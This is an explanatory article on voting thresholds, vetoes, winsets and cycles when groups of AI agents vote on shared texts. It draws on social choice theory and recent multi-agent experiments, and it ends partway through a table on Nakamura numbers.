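# Voting Thresholds and Vetoes When AI Agents Must Agree on a Shared Text

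## How a group of AI agents drafts and adopts a text

A voting threshold is the number of yes votes a proposal needs to take effect, and a veto is one voter's power to defeat a proposal however the others vote. Legislatures, company boards and international organisations use both. So do some groups of AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that receive instructions, exchange messages and act through software tools. When several agents must agree on one set of rules, policy or agreement, they need a rule for when a draft is adopted. That rule limits which compromises can pass and which drafts are worth proposing, and it can keep an old text in force even when most agents want to change it.

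Most of the theory comes from the study of human committees. Social choice theory examines how individual preferences combine into a collective decision, and it took its modern form with Kenneth Arrow's work in 1951. Political scientists added spatial models, which represent voters and proposals as points in a space, and also analyzed actors who hold vetoes. Experiments with language-model agents that write and vote on common rules are much more recent.

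### One round of drafting

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, used a simple version of the procedure. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, started with a blank constitution and played one of three games: gathering resources on a grid, paying into a common fund, or trading. Every ten turns, each agent received the current constitution and a summary of results so far, and could propose up to two amendments to add, modify or repeal a rule. Each amendment included its exact wording and a justification. Every agent then voted YEA, NAY or ABSTAIN on each amendment and gave a brief reason. An amendment passed if it received more YEA than NAY votes, and the software copied its wording into the instructions that all agents read before their next moves. The agents voted without debating first because the experimenters had switched off an optional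 debate stage.

An overseer program removed the weakest performer every ten turns, so the agents had something at stake. But the voting prompt asked them to consider whether an amendment would make the whole society more stable and cooperative. Votes in this experiment therefore mix an agent's own interests with its estimate of the common good, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

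A proposer, or agenda setter, is an agent that chooses which draft goes to the vote. All six agents could act as proposers, but across thirty runs none proposed costly punishment, a rule under which agents spend their own tokens to reduce the wealth of those who contribute little. An automated search for good constitutions did find such a rule for the common-fund game. The voting threshold did not directly block the rule, since no draft containing it reached a vote.

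The fallback text, or status quo, is the text that holds if no draft passes. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) points out that a no vote on a single proposal is a vote for the status quo. This remains true when a group writes its first constitution, because the fallback is then to have no constitution. The six agents began with no constitution, and any rule they adopted became part of the fallback for the next round.

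### Where agents write common rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery and wrote their laws as short Python programs. A checker tested each proposed law on a copy of the simulated world, and the voters received a summary of its effects. If a majority approved the law, it ran automatically in every later round. Laws could cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. In the main runs, the agents made 2,171 proposals and enacted 531, so about three-quarters of the proposals left the existing law unchanged.

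In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents at the town hall could propose new rules, allocations of shared resources or sanctions on particular agents, and a proposal needed 70 per cent approval. In the town that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. Only about seven votes were against, so even requiring unanimity among voters could have blocked at most about seven proposals. Agents running on GPT-5-mini cast no votes at all, although there were proposals to vote on. In a town that mixed models from four developers, approval was close to 55 per cent. These figures come from one representative run per town, but they suggest that the choice of threshold has little effect when agents approve nearly everything.

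Experimenters can also build dissent into their design. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, held 40 "constitutional assemblies" in which a single language model played six or seven characters, among them a Libertarian, a Communitarian and, in some sessions, an adversary called the Hegemon. The assemblies produced 627 clauses and a voting record for each. The most common themes drew almost no dissent except from the Hegemon. Under a unanimity rule, the Hegemon alone could have blocked clauses that nearly all the other characters accepted.

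Some decentralised autonomous organisations, which are online bodies whose members vote publicly on proposals, have begun to try AI delegates. *DAO-AI* (2025) reports that an AI agent's simulated votes on such proposals matched the final outcome about 93 per cent of the time. This is evidence that an agent can reproduce a community's decisions, but not of how several agents with opposed instructions would bargain over a draft.

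Many multi-agent systems have no voting threshold. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 frameworks. In 23 of them one agent decided, or in one case a small group. Another 13 used some form of popular vote, one maximised a numerical measure of benefit, and 15 had no collective decision or did not specify one. The survey treats majority voting and full consensus as variants of plurality voting, in which the most popular option wins. That grouping is too coarse for a study of thresholds, because five of the 13 voting frameworks required consensus, so any one agent could block a decision.

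Leaving the text to one agent is still a viable option. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied software teams in which a project-manager agent wrote a safety specification for eight coding agents without a vote. The specification, together with the appointment of one coder as safety lead, was the most reliable way to bring a team's safety back to the level of a single agent. However, all the agents shared a goal, and the experiment did not compare the manager's specification with one the team had voted on.

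Picking the most popular option can also remove the fallback from the ballot. Shapiro and Talmon reproduce an example with nine voters, three drafts (a, b and c) and a status quo s:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | c, s, a, b |
| 3 | a, s, b, c |
| 2 | b, s, c, a |

If each voter names a favourite, c wins with four votes, although five of the nine would rather keep s. If they vote on each draft against s instead, a gets three yes votes, b gets two and c gets four. None reaches the five needed for a majority, so the status quo stays in place.

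### Counting the votes

A draft passes if at least q of the n agents vote yes, where q is the threshold. Under simple majority, q is the smallest whole number above n/2. Under a two-thirds rule, it is 2n/3 rounded up to a whole number, and under unanimity it is n. In small groups, different rules can require the same number of votes. With six agents, simple majority and two-thirds both require four votes. With ten agents, the 70 per cent threshold in Emergence World and a two-thirds rule both require seven.

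The outcome also depends on which agents the rule counts. Niranjani and colleagues counted only votes for and against, so one YEA and five abstentions would carry an amendment that would fail if the rule required four of all six agents. Designers also define "majority" differently. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) sets majority consensus at 50 per cent of the agents, so three out of six is enough, but a three-to-three split failed under Niranjani and colleagues' rule.

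A veto holder is an agent that can defeat a draft by voting no, however many others vote yes. Unanimity makes every agent a veto holder, but a system can also give one agent a veto and require only a simple majority of the rest. A veto can stop any change but cannot remove the fallback, hence Clark Kerr's remark, quoted by Shapiro and Talmon, that "the status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed".

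### Different interests and different information

Two agents may vote differently because their interests conflict or because their beliefs differ. Interests clearly conflicted in Rehm's fishery, where agents often wrote removal rules in general terms and only the preview before the vote showed whom a rule would expel. Agents running on the model Qwen 3.5 122B approved their own bill 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3 per cent when it named the bill's author.

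*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes the other kind of disagreement, in which no agent stands to gain from the wrong answer. Three agents work on the same mathematics problem and answer 17, 17 and 13. The majority answer, 17, is wrong, and the majority moves to 13 after the agents read each other's reasoning.

When agents' interests conflict, a no vote signals that the draft would leave that agent worse off, and a higher threshold protects more agents from such losses. When their information differs, a no vote suggests that the draft may be mistaken, and the threshold sets how much agreement the group requires before acting on its best guess. In that case, exchanging reasons may remove the disagreement altogether. Most tests of voting among language models concern differences in information. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiments, which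 used multiple-choice questions with known answers, whereas a group may also have to decide matters on which no option is objectively correct. Greater accuracy on questions with known answers does not show that a voting rule produces good compromises.

### Texts as points

Working out which drafts can pass requires an account of how agents vote, and the spatial model is a simple one. It treats every possible text as a point and gives each agent an ideal text, the version it would choose if it decided alone. Of two texts, the agent prefers the one nearer to its ideal. Here, "prefers" refers only to how the agent votes, not to any inner life.

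Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, apply this model to collaborative writing. Write p for an agent's ideal text, r for the fallback, x for the draft and d for distance. In the basic version the agent votes yes exactly when

d(p, x) < d(p, r).

In one example, the ideal texts of agents A, B and C lie at distances 9, 6 and 8 from the status quo. A mediator, meaning a system with no stake of its own that suggests compromises, offers B and C a text at distance 1 from each of their ideals. Both accept, and the process stops because two out of three is a majority. A never votes, but the distances imply that it would have accepted too. A's ideal lies 3 from B's and 5 from C's, so the compromise is at most 3 + 1 = 4 from A's ideal and at least 5 − 1 = 4. It is therefore exactly 4 away, much nearer than the status quo at 9. The draft is a mutual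 gain, meaning that every agent prefers it to the status quo, so it would also have passed under unanimity.

The winset of a fallback text is the set of all drafts that would beat it under the voting rule. With threshold q and no vetoes, the winset contains every draft that at least q agents prefer to the fallback. If an agent holds a veto, that agent must also prefer the draft. The core is the set of texts whose winset is empty. Once such a text is in place, no other draft can replace it unless the agents' preferences or the voting rule change.

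Language fits this geometry imperfectly. "Agents may share user data" and "Agents may not share user data" differ by one word and mean opposite things, so a measure based on wording could treat them as close. Software can instead place sentences by estimated meaning, and Briman and colleagues use this approach to search for compromises. They acknowledge that distance in such a space may not reflect preferences in every domain. They assume that it does in their simulations, so the simulations cannot test this.

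The model also assumes that an agent's vote depends only on the text and the fallback. Rehm's results count against this. With the law and the state of the fishery held fixed, adding one sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. In *NomicLaw* (2025), where language-model agents propose, justify and vote on rules, agents switched votes in 58 per cent of rounds on average. This switching is a reason for caution about treating agents' ideals as fixed, though it does not prove that they moved.

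*A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing (Full Version)* (2025) treats a document as an unordered set of paragraphs, each of which agents approve or disapprove. This avoids measuring how far apart two whole documents are, but counting votes separately for each paragraph does not show whether two popular paragraphs contradict each other.

### Seven agents and a retention period

A dispute over a single number avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose seven agents, each acting for a different department, must decide how many days their company keeps its AI systems' logs. If no draft passes, the period is 65 days.

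| Agent's ideal, in days | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the fallback of 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The agents have the same facts but different interests, so they want different periods. Each cares only about how far the period is from its ideal number of days, in either direction, and votes for a draft only if it is strictly nearer to that ideal than the fallback of 65 days. The 40-day agent, for instance, votes for any period longer than 15 days and shorter than 65, but rejects 15 because it is as far from 40 as 65 is. If all seven votes count, a draft needs four under simple majority, five under a two-thirds rule and seven under unanimity. Six agents want a period shorter than the fallback, and one wants a longer one.

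## Majority, two-thirds and unanimity on a single disputed clause

In the retention dispute, the voting threshold determines which agent's ideal limits what can pass. An agent with ideal p prefers a draft x to the fallback s when x lies strictly between s and 2p − s, the point equally far from p on the other side. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, calls that point the reflection of s through the ideal. The reflection of the 65-day fallback through 50 is 35, so the agent whose ideal is 50 days votes for any period between 35 and 65 days.

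The 60-day agent accepts only periods between 55 and 65. Among agents whose ideals lie below the fallback, each narrower range sits inside the wider ones. If the 50-day agent accepts a draft, the agents at 10, 20, 30 and 40 also accept it, which gives it five votes.

To generalise, number the ideals from smallest to largest, p(1) to p(n). If the fallback lies above p(q), the q-th smallest ideal, at least q agents want a lower number, and the winset is every x with

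2p(q) − s < x < s.

The mirror case works the same way. If the fallback lies below p(n−q+1), at least q agents want a higher number, and the winset runs from s up to 2p(n−q+1) − s. If the fallback lies between those two ideals, or on one of them, nothing passes. With the fallback at 65 days, the seven agents get these results:

| Votes needed | Ideal that sets the limit | Periods that pass | Whole-day drafts |
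|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (simple majority) | 40 | between 15 and 65 | 49 |
| 5 (two-thirds) | 50 | between 35 and 65 | 29 |
| 6 | 60 | between 55 and 65 | 9 |
| 7 (unanimity) | none | none | 0 |

Under unanimity, the 70-day agent blocks every shorter period and the other six block every longer one.

The threshold also determines which agents a draft can leave worse off. Under simple majority, a 16-day draft passes with the votes of the agents at 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the 50-day agent ends up 34 days from its ideal instead of 15. If a draft needs five votes, it must bring the 50-day agent closer to its ideal to pass. The same is true for the 60-day agent at six votes and the 70-day agent at seven. But protecting the 70-day agent, who is only 5 days from its ideal, leaves the 10-day agent 55 days from its own. Which passing draft the group adopts depends on the proposer.

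### Which periods survive

A fallback above p(q) loses to some shorter period, and one below p(n−q+1) loses to some longer period. The remaining periods, from p(n−q+1) to p(q) inclusive, form the core. When four votes are required, the only period in the core is 40 days. The core runs from 30 to 50 days at five votes, from 20 to 60 at six and from 10 to 70 at seven. The 65-day fallback is in the core only under unanimity.

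Suppose the fallback were 30 days. Four agents would want a longer period and two a shorter one, so under simple majority any period between 30 and 50 days would pass. If five votes were needed, 30 days would survive, even if someone had typed 30 by mistake for 40, because only four agents would vote for the correction. The same rule would protect a carefully chosen 30-day period from a narrow majority. A higher threshold protects more fallback texts, good or bad, because a text's survival depends on where it lies among the agents' ideals, not on how it became the fallback.

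Miller associates a large core with unresponsiveness and gridlock, and considers a small core, ideally a single text, best. That judgement suits a group whose fallback is arbitrary, but it is less convincing where outsiders have relied on the existing text, since they may value a rule that is hard to change.

Miller shows that in this setting one text beats another exactly when both "pivots" prefer it. The pivots are the agents whose ideals mark the ends of the core. When five votes are required, these are the 30-day and 50-day agents. A mediator that knew who they were could test a draft on them alone. Moving the 10-day agent's ideal to 25 days would not change any result.

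The winset's limits depend on the assumption that an agent dislikes a period 10 days too short as much as one 10 days too long. The core requires only single-peaked preferences, meaning that an agent always prefers the nearer of two periods on the same side of its ideal. If the 50-day agent cared more about losing logs early and rejected anything under 45 days, the five-vote winset would shrink to the periods between 45 and 65 days, but the core would still run from 30 to 50.

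With an even number of agents, simple majority usually leaves a small range of stable texts. Without the 70-day agent, the remaining six would need four votes, and every period from 30 to 40 days would be in the core. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) notes that a core on one dimension can be a single point only if that point is some voter's ideal. A compromise that is nobody's first choice can therefore be stable only if other texts are stable too.

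### What is special about simple majority

The result for seven agents and four votes is an instance of the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black published in 1948. The theorem assumes an odd number of voters, one dimension, single-peaked preferences and simple majority, and concludes that the median voter's ideal beats every alternative. In the example, the agents at 40, 50, 60 and 70 prefer 40 days to anything shorter, and those at 10, 20, 30 and 40 prefer it to anything longer, so 40 always has at least four votes.

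Vlek explains in *Duncan Black* that Black also assumed the committee votes on each motion against every other. The theorem does not predict that a single vote against the fallback will produce 40 days, because 16 or 64 days could also win that vote. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the conclusion also does not carry over to choices that differ in more than one respect.

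An agent's preferences may not be single-peaked even over a single number. It might want 10 days for privacy, accept 70 for a full audit trail, and like 40 least because it provides neither. In the experiments described earlier, agents voted on whole rules, not on every pair of values for one number, so the results do not show whether AI agents' preferences are single-peaked. A designer could find out by asking each agent to choose between every pair of periods. Repeating the questions in different words would be sensible, given how much one sentence of framing changed votes in Rehm's fishery.

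May's theorem, from 1952, concerns a choice between just two options. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, states it with four conditions:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which voter cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike.
- Almost resoluteness: if there is a tie, a change in any one vote breaks it.
- Non-negative responsiveness: extra support never hurts an option.

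Simple majority of the votes cast is the only rule that meets all four. A five-vote rule for seven agents fails neutrality because three votes can keep the fallback but four cannot replace it. Even simple majority fails neutrality if a tie keeps the fallback, as it did among the six constitution-writing agents in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment.

*May's theorem in one dimension* (Duggan, 2017) connects this result to the spatial model. When preferences are single-peaked and no voter is indifferent between two options, Duggan can replace May's responsiveness condition with the requirements that the group's preferences never form a cycle and that the rule respect unanimous preferences. Only majority rule with an odd number of voters meets these requirements together with anonymity and neutrality.

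Neither theorem shows that a group should want neutrality. Someone who thinks the existing text deserves protection rejects that condition, and May's theorem gives them no reason to accept it.

The Rae–Taylor theorem identifies the voting rule a member should prefer before it knows which drafts will come up. Douglas Rae proposed the theorem, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Its standard form assumes that each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any draft, independently of the others, and finds it as bad for a wanted draft to fail as for an unwanted one to pass. Under these assumptions, simple majority gives each member the best chance of getting its way.

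The reason is easy to see with numbers. If an agent's vote isn't decisive, the outcome matches its wishes half the time. If it is decisive, the outcome always matches. An agent's vote is decisive when exactly q − 1 of the other n − 1 agents vote yes, so its chance of getting its way is

1/2 + 1/2 × C(n−1, q−1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(n−1, q−1) is the number of ways to choose q − 1 agents from n − 1. For seven agents this gives 65.6 per cent at four votes, 61.7 at five, 54.7 at six and 50.8 under unanimity.

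The retention dispute does not meet these assumptions, because the agents already know their interests and six of them want a shorter period. The theorem is more useful for choosing a standing rule before any dispute arises. Even then, independence is doubtful for AI agents that share a model or similar instructions. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) examine rules that treat voters alike and give none of them a reason to misreport their preferences. Majority rule gives members the highest expected benefit in many settings, but in some settings where preferences are correlated, another rule is better for everyone. Correlation is therefore a reason to check the case for majority rule, though not in itself an argument for a higher threshold.

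### The case for requiring more votes

One argument for a higher threshold is that a bad change may cost its opponents more than a good one brings its supporters. Suppose that k of n agents each gain g from a draft and the others each lose l. Passing it increases the total benefit when kg > (n − k)l, or

k/n > l / (g + l).

If each opponent loses as much as each supporter gains, adopting the clause breaks even when half the group supports it. If each opponent loses twice as much, the break-even point rises to two thirds, which requires five votes in a group of seven.

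Shortening a retention period has this kind of asymmetry, since nobody can recover a deleted log. But a five-vote rule would apply equally to lengthening the period, which deletes nothing. The calculation justifies one fixed threshold only if the ratio of losses to gains stays roughly constant from draft to draft.

Constitutions and company law often set special voting rules for certain decisions. Black, in *The Decisions of a Committee Using a Special Majority* (1987), mentions requirements of three-fourths or four-fifths. The economist Anthony Downs opposed such rules, arguing that if a group must act without full agreement, it is better for more voters to overrule fewer than the reverse. As Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market* recounts, he objected that any rule stricter than a simple majority gives power to a minority. In the retention dispute, a five-vote rule would let three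 agents block a draft and so keep 65 days, but not impose a draft of their own.

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell went much further and argued for unanimity, or something close to it, in tax decisions. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), a translation of his 1896 essay, he described his proposal as more a method for achieving whatever justice was attainable than a new principle. Thomas (2023) explains in *Knut Wicksell* that Wicksell wanted parliament to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it. If the spending was worth more than it cost, some division of the cost would leave everyone better off, so everyone could approve it. If no such division could be found, Wicksell took that as proof that the spending was not worthwhile.

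His argument depends on adjusting the cost shares, and a dispute over one number leaves nothing to adjust. Moving from 65 days to 40 would bring the agents at 10, 20, 30 and 40 each 25 days closer to their ideals, and the 50-day agent 5 days closer. The 60-day agent would be 15 days further away and the 70-day agent 25 days further. The gains total 105 days and the losses 40, yet unanimity blocks the change.

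Suppose that the departments also share storage credits, each worth as much to any agent as one day's distance. The four agents that gain 25 could give up 12 credits each, 48 in total, with 18 going to the 60-day agent and 30 to the 70-day agent. All seven agents would then be better off, so the combined draft could pass unanimously. Unanimity is much less restrictive when a draft can include compensation, provided that no agent holds out for a larger share.

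*The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006) notes that Wicksell was mainly concerned with how to finance public spending once its composition was settled. His case for unanimity is harder to apply to a clause such as one on whether agents may share user data, unless the group can attach some divisible burden or benefit to it.

Wicksell also saw the risk in his own proposal. According to Thomas, the injustices that worried him included both accidental parliamentary majorities and obstruction by a minority with a veto. Wicksell accepted approximate unanimity, such as three quarters or seven eighths, as a reasonable alternative. In a group of seven, three quarters rounds up to six votes, which would allow periods between 55 and 65 days without any compensation. Seven eighths rounds up to all seven, so every agent would still have the veto that the lower threshold was meant to remove.

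### Abstentions and rounding

In a small group, one abstention can matter as much as the choice between majority and two-thirds. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes four totals that a group can measure its yes votes against: all seats, filled seats, members present, and members who voted. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no under any of the first three, while under the fourth only no votes count against a draft.

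In the retention dispute, a 20-day draft gets four yes votes and three no votes if everyone votes, so it fails a two-thirds rule. If the 60-day agent abstains, the draft has four of the six votes cast, exactly two thirds. It then passes if the rule counts votes cast and fails if it counts all seven agents. The abstaining agent could end up 40 days from its ideal instead of 5. Likewise, if unanimity means only that nobody votes no, a 56-day draft passes once the 70-day agent abstains.

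Instructions to AI agents should therefore explain what abstaining does. Software also has to handle an agent that times out or returns an unreadable answer. Under a rule that counts all agents, the missing vote works as a no vote, even though the agent may have had no objection. If only votes cast are counted, one or two agents could decide for a silent group. This is a practical concern, since the GPT-5-mini agents in *Emergence World* cast no votes at all.

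A quorum, a minimum level of participation, reduces that risk. Christoff and Grossi (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, observe that real voting rules often combine a minimum turnout with a minimum share of the votes cast. But a quorum can let opponents defeat a draft by not voting, even when they would lose the vote. Suppose seven agents decide by simple majority of the votes cast, and at least five must vote. If the three opponents of the 20-day draft vote no, it passes four to three. If all three stay silent, only four agents have voted and the draft fails.

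Because votes are whole numbers, "at least two thirds" requires the same number of votes as a simple majority in groups of three, four or six. The two thresholds first differ in a group of five. Miller writes the two-thirds rule as "more than two thirds", which requires one more vote than "at least two thirds" whenever the group's size is a multiple of three.

| Agents | Simple majority | At least two thirds | More than two thirds |
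|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

For three agents, "more than two thirds" means unanimity. A programmer who stores a two-thirds threshold as 0.67 can also require unanimity by accident, because 0.67 × 3 = 2.01, which rounds up to three votes. Flater's software avoids this problem by storing the threshold as an exact fraction.

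### When most drafts fail

If the seven agents voted on drafts with periods picked at random from 10 to 70 whole days, excluding the fallback, 82 per cent would pass if four votes were required, 48 per cent if five were, 15 per cent if six were, and none under unanimity. Approval falls because each higher threshold shrinks the winset, the set of periods that enough agents prefer to the fallback.

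Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo (2026), in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules*, studied a related effect in a simulated parliament of 1,000 legislators, which were simple programs with fixed voting rules, not language models. Some belonged to one of two parties and the rest were independents. In each vote, a randomly chosen legislator made a proposal. Everyone could see its social benefit, and each voter's personal benefit was random. An independent voted yes if both benefits met its own standards. Party members backed every proposal from their own side and judged all others by a common party standard. The simulation ran 1,000 votes per parliament and 1,000 parliaments for each combination of settings.

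In the polarised case, the larger party held 55 per cent of the party seats. With no independents, it had 550 votes, enough to pass its proposals alone under simple majority, which required 501. The two-thirds rule required 668, so the smaller party's 450 members could block them.

Adding independents made agreement harder, because on average only about a quarter of them supported a typical proposal. Even with both parties in favour, a typical proposal with N legislators and I independents reached a required share r only if

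(N − I) + I/4 ≥ rN + 1.

With 1,000 legislators, this condition fails above about 665 independents under simple majority and above about 443 under two-thirds. With 500 independents, the two parties and a quarter of the independents provide 625 votes, which is more than the 501 required for a simple majority but fewer than the 668 required for two-thirds. Millar-Sáez and colleagues found that under the two-thirds rule, the approval rate fell sharply past 443 independents and their measure of efficiency dropped to nearly zero. That measure multiplies the percentage of proposals approved by their average social benefit.

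When one party was dominant, stricter thresholds could be as efficient as simple majority or more so. Having more independents raised the average social benefit of the proposals that passed but reduced the number that passed. Under simple majority in the polarised case, efficiency peaked at roughly 160 independents, when the larger party needed some of their votes but could still get enough of them.

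The legislators could not negotiate or revise a failed proposal, so the collapse applies to groups that vote on drafts as they arrive. A group that can revise its drafts can do better as long as the winset is not empty. When six votes are needed, a proposer who knows the 60-day agent's ideal can pass any period from 56 to 64 days every time, but under unanimity, changing the number of days will not help.

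## Texts with many clauses: cycles, contradictions and the thresholds that prevent them

At least one period was always safe from replacement when only a single number was in dispute, but with several disputed clauses, every possible version may be open to replacement by some coalition under simple majority. A group that votes on its clauses one at a time by simple majority can also adopt clauses that contradict each other. Higher thresholds prevent both problems, and the required threshold is calculated in much the same way for each.

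Suppose nine agents, in three blocs of three, must choose between drafts A, B and C of a data-sharing policy.

| Bloc | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by six votes to three. Blocs 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Every agent has a consistent ranking, but the group's preferences form a cycle. This is known as a Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

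If A is the fallback, C can replace it, B can replace C, and A can then replace B, so the text in force depends on when the voting stops. Requiring at least two thirds doesn't prevent this cycle, because six of nine is exactly two thirds. Requiring more than two thirds, or seven votes, does prevent it, since no draft has more than six supporters against another, but this keeps whichever draft is already in force. Some counting methods, such as the one in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), can pick a winner despite a cycle, though three identical margins would leave even that method with a tie.

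If three voters each rank three drafts at random, the chance of a cycle is one in 18 (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) extends this to longer lists by dividing T drafts into separate groups of three. The chance of at least one cycle is then no lower than 1 − (17/18)ᵏ, where k is T/3 rounded down. For 30 drafts, this lower bound is about 44 per cent. However, agents with similar instructions would not rank drafts at random, and a cycle among the weaker drafts doesn't matter if one draft beats all the others.

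### Two disputed numbers

Cycles also arise when agents prefer whichever text is nearer to their ideal. Suppose the company's log policy sets how many days it keeps logs and how many days' notice a department gets before outsiders read them. A policy of 40/60 means 40 days' retention and 60 days' notice. Three agents want 40/40, three want 70/40 and three want 40/70. Each gives a day of retention the same weight as a day of notice and measures distance in a straight line.

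| Text | Distance for bloc 1 (ideal 40/40) | Distance for bloc 2 (ideal 70/40) | Distance for bloc 3 (ideal 40/70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/40 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 65/65 | 35.4 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 65/20 | 32.0 | 20.6 | 55.9 |
| 20/20 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 53.9 |

The agents begin with 40/40 in force. Blocs 2 and 3 vote to replace it with 65/65. Blocs 1 and 2 then vote for 65/20, and finally blocs 1 and 3 vote for 20/20. Each draft passes by six votes to three, but all nine agents prefer the original text to the final one. A fourth vote would restore 40/40 unanimously, and the sequence could start again.

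In 1967 the political economist Charles Plott showed how symmetrically agents' ideals must be arranged around a text for it to survive every majority vote. In the simplest case, with an odd number of agents, the text is one agent's ideal and the other agents' ideals form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. A change can bring the text closer to at most one agent in each pair, so it never gets a majority. For example, 40/40 is unbeaten if five agents want 40/40, 20/40, 70/40, 40/20 and 40/60. If the agent that wants 70/40 changes its ideal to 70/50, the draft 39/44 beats 40/40 by three votes to two, and every other text can be beaten too.

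Matthews (1980), in *Pairwise Symmetry Conditions for Voting Equilibria*, derived similar conditions for a wider class of rules that treat voters alike, including for texts at the edge of what is feasible. The symmetry these conditions require is unlikely to occur by chance. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, concluded that the known conditions for a stable majority outcome fail when tastes differ even modestly, and that for most purposes they are probably about as restrictive as requiring identical preferences.

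McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when every text can be beaten by another, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any text to almost any other, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point. The three votes that led from 40/40 to 20/20 are a small example.

### What McKelvey's theorem leaves open

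The theorem shows that such a path exists, but not that a group will follow it. According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), a proposer who wants to exploit the path must know every voter's preferences. Voters must also be willing to support a draft they only barely prefer, and must vote on each draft without planning for the next. In the example, bloc 2 supports the move from 65/65 to 65/20 and ends up at 20/20, more than twice as far from its ideal as 65/65. An agent that foresaw the third vote would have had good reason to oppose the second draft.

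The outcome also depends on the voting procedure. If the original fallback must enter the last vote, as parliamentary procedure normally requires, only a text that beats it can replace it. The text 20/20 could then never replace 40/40, whatever the earlier votes decided.

Feld and colleagues also show that votes tend to move the text towards the middle. A median line is one with no more than half of the ideals on either side. A text is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. If the lines do not all meet at one point, the smallest circle that touches all of them, known as the yolk, indicates how far the group is from having a stable text. For the three blocs, the yolk is centred near 49/49 and has a radius of about 9 days. A single vote can move the text further from the centre by at most twice that radius, which is less than 18 days. Getting from 40/40 to a text 200 days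 from the centre would take at least eleven votes, and the drafts would have to alternate between coalitions.

These limits weaken the inference that anything will happen because anything can. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that some scholars thought the instability results ruled out a science of politics, while others were more optimistic. Small changes to procedure can also restore stability. Feld and Grofman, in *Stability induced by no quibbling*, find that outcomes settle if voters refuse to consider drafts too similar to the current text. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* shows that if an unbeaten text exists, a designer could in theory construct a voting procedure that reaches it from any starting point.

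### How high the threshold must be

A higher threshold can guarantee a stable text without any symmetry among the agents. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved the exact condition. If a text can vary along m independent dimensions, at least one version is safe from replacement, whatever the agents want, when

q > nm/(m + 1).

At any threshold of nm/(m + 1) or lower, some set of preferences leaves no stable text. The result requires a bounded range of texts and convex preferences. Preferences are convex, roughly, if an agent that prefers each of two texts to a third also prefers any blend of the two to the third.

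For nine agents and two dimensions, the threshold must exceed 9 × 2/3 = 6, so the group needs a seven-vote rule. Greenberg also covers a fixed list of T drafts, for which the threshold must exceed n(T − 1)/T. Nine agents choosing among three drafts also need seven votes.

A high threshold prevents short cycles because the winning coalitions must overlap. Suppose seven of nine agents must approve each change and four drafts form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, C beating D and D beating A. Each of the four winning coalitions leaves out at most two agents, so together they leave out at most eight, and at least one agent belongs to all four. That agent would have to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which no consistent ranking allows. With five drafts, the coalitions can together leave out all nine agents, and a cycle becomes possible.

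*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) defines the Nakamura number as the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member in common. If q of n agents must approve a draft, and q is less than n, this number is n/(n − q) rounded up. According to Kenjiro Nakamura's 1979 theorem, as *Computability of simple games* (2007) states it, a finite list always contains an unbeaten draft exactly when it has fewer drafts than the Nakamura number. The number of drafts has no such limit under unanimity, or whenever at least one agent has a veto, because an agent with a veto belongs to every winning coalition.

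| Votes needed out of nine | Nakamura number | Drafts with a stable one guaranteed | Dimensions with a stable text guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
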